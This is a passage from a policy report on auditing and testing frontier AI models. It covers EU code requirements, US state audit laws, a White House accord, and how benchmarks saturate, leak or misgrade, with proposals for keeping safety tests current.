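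The code also does not require the outside test for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. But two models that both score 97% on a saturated benchmark may differ greatly in what they can do. The code partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, a safety margin and no other known difference that would materially increase the risk.

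Small firms can put less detail in their reports, make a single board member responsible for overseeing risk, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. But the test is no easier for them, so they would still pay most of the $1 million bill in the earlier example.

Under Measure 4.1, the developer must define its own risk levels and explain what risk it considers acceptable, with a safety margin. If a model's risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The developer must also write a detailed justification for going ahead and list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. This is effectively a safety case, and the list gives the AI Office specific conditions to check later.

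### State laws in America

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement of the American rules. SB 315, which the state's governor signed in July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each developer writes, publishes and annually updates its own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue (MS Law Group, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't become compulsory until a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

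New York's RAISE Act has much the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it doesn't require an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with laws under which developers assess their own risks and disclose the results. Self-assessment is easy to administer, but the public has to trust the developer's account. A clean audit under the Illinois law would add evidence that the developer had followed its plan, but not that the plan was any good.

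California has regulated AI auditors before requiring any audits. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029. According to Mondaq (2026), auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who in the past 12 months had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and the remedies for any faults it found. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations.

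An audit under SB 813 may help a company that is sued over harm from its model, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Suppose a developer has a 40% chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit and a clean audit would reduce that to 30%. The audit is worth $5 million to the developer even if it reveals nothing about the model, so the developer will prefer the auditor most likely to find nothing wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. California's rules on auditor independence reduce that danger, but the company still chooses the auditor.

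An executive order of 18 September 2026 brought some of California's deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish its criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register of auditors. The order also gave officials until 16 November 2026 to advise on placing these auditors inside frontier companies and having them verify the companies' safety plans. If California required both, its law would be closer to Illinois's.

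Virginia is at an earlier stage and has asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the California bills.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. The auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", a narrower question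 than whether its models are safe.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) points out that the accord establishes no single testing method or common auditor. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord also does not specify who is qualified to assess a company, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so it would profit from a rule requiring qualifications like its own. But anyone can check the criticism against the accord's wording, and the varied terms OpenAI gave its four assessors support it. One of Desai's examples is an assessor reviewing controls it helped design. California's ban on auditors reviewing their own work would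 cover that case, but the accord does not address it.

### How tests stop working

Any of these rules can fail if the tests behind them go stale. The clearest figures come from benchmarks of mathematics and programming.

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection of very hard mathematics problems, was saturated 14 months after its launch. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

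The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. If errors were equally common in Tier 4 and each one made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version. The original 5% would then equal about 9% on the new one, so the correction explains little of the rise.

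SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real software, using automated checks of each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of the 138 of its 500 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, had checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that solved every task in its own way might therefore score only 84%, while one that remembered the published fixes could score higher. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. In 2026 it also found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark.

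These benchmarks measure ability, not safety, but safety tests can develop the same faults. Their effect depends on whether a high score is a bad sign, as in a test of hacking, or a good one, as in a test of refusing harmful requests.

| Fault | Test of a dangerous ability | Test of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Models reach the top score | The test flags every model | The test clears every model |
| Models have seen the questions | More false alarms | More false passes |
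| The grading rejects good answers | More false passes | More false alarms |

Suppose a regulator flags any model that completes at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks, but the grader rejects correct solutions to a fifth of them. A model that can do 60% of the tasks scores about 48%, so the regulator clears it.

Safety tests won't necessarily become outdated as quickly as FrontierMath did. Developers compete for high scores in mathematics and programming, but they have less reason to advertise how well a model could help someone make a virus. Refusal depends on how the developer trains each model, so it can get worse from one model to the next. Hacking is closer to programming, and the hacking test CyberGym is already nearly saturated. A trial with human novices has no list of answers for a model to memorise, but its result still goes out of date when a better model appears.

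### Trial runs before the duty binds

Before a test becomes compulsory, the regulator can run it on real models without penalising anyone for the result. This trial shows how much work the test takes and how often it flags models that a thorough test clears, and it gives experts time to look for faulty questions. If 5% of the questions are faulty, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Experts should also review the questions where the strongest models' answers were marked wrong, because correct answers that were wrongly rejected are easiest to find there.

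The EU's duties applied from August 2025, but enforcement began a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the intervening year as time for developers to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. Illinois likewise allows a year between the start of its law and the first compulsory audits. These delays only work as trial periods if somebody runs the tests during them and publishes the problems they find.

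A long trial also uses up some of the test's useful life. Illinois's audit duty starts about 18 months after the governor signed the law, which is longer than FrontierMath's hardest tier took to saturate. If the law had named a test that saturated as quickly, that test could have been useless by the time anyone had to take it.

### Unpublished and rotating questions

Even private questions can leak, but replacing some each year limits the damage. Suppose the regulator replaces 100 of a test's 400 questions, and a new model gets 92% of the 300 old questions right but only 74% of the 100 new ones. With that many questions, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about nine points, so either the old questions have leaked or the new ones are harder. To find out which, testers can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before anyone wrote any of the questions. If it does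 equally well on both, a leak is the more likely explanation.

Developers can't point out mistakes in questions they never see, so independent experts have to review them. The EU code suggests that testers can show their results are reproducible by securely giving the AI Office enough of the test's data and code. It also bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission. Otherwise, a developer could collect private questions by recording what the evaluators ask its model.

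### Review dates and replacement triggers

The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years. That interval is reasonable for the legal duty but too long for the tests. If a test stops working after 14 months and is reviewed at 24, developers will spend ten months running a test that no longer works. With reviews every six months, the regulator would replace it at month 18, four months after it stopped working.

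The code sets shorter cycles for some requirements. Developers must reassess their overall safety plans at least every 12 months and generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The drafters also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance between reviews.

A regulator can also state in advance which findings will force it to replace a test before the next review:

- The strongest models all score close to the highest score that the test allows.
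- Experts find faults in more than 5% of a random sample of questions.
- Models do much better on old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty.
- A random thorough check finds a dangerous model that the test cleared.

The first limit has to allow for faulty tasks. For example, a rule that replaced SWE-bench Verified when scores reached 90% might never take effect if faulty tasks kept scores below that level.

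The EU code requires a developer to update its report on a model if new developments materially improve testing methods or undermine the tests it used. But the developer is the first to judge whether that has happened, and admitting it creates more work. Numerical triggers that the regulator checks leave less room for argument.

The regulator also needs a replacement ready. If a new test takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, and the current one should last 14 months, work on the new one has to start by month nine.

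### Comparing results with later incidents

Incident reports can show whether good test results were meaningful. Under the EU code, developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. They must also analyse the causes. A regulator can then compare each incident with the model's earlier test results and check whether the test covered that kind of failure.

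Suppose 20 models did well on a test and 20 barely passed, and people had ten billion conversations with each group. If the first group caused nine serious incidents and the second caused ten, the scores are probably a poor guide to safety. If the numbers were two and 17, the test would look useful. The comparison has to adjust for use, because a popular model will tend to have more incidents than an obscure one that is equally safe.

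Serious incidents are rare, so a regulator may wait years for enough of them. Near misses are more common and provide earlier evidence. The EU code already tells developers to consider them when assessing risk. The regulator could ask every developer for the same information about near misses, so it can compare them across companies.

### How much stability developers need

Developers can fairly object to frequent changes, because they plan releases months ahead and a new test introduced when a model is nearly finished can delay the release. The EU code's drafters gave predictability as a reason for reviewing the code on a regular schedule. Changing a test also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

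The costs of testing and of switching to a new test burden small developers most. A law that covers them should therefore change its tests less often or provide funding for the switch.

The regulator can update the tests without changing the legal duty. The law would state what a test has to show, and the regulator would publish the list of accepted tests on fixed dates, with six months' notice of any change. A model already undergoing its full assessment could finish under the old list. The regulator could run both the old and new tests for one round so that people could compare results across years.

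Six months' notice is too long if the current test is clearing dangerous models. The EU code's drafters wanted to allow emergency changes that take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases. A regulator could define those cases in advance, such as when a thorough check finds that the test cleared a dangerous model. Developers could then plan for ordinary changes but would have no right to keep using a test that has failed.
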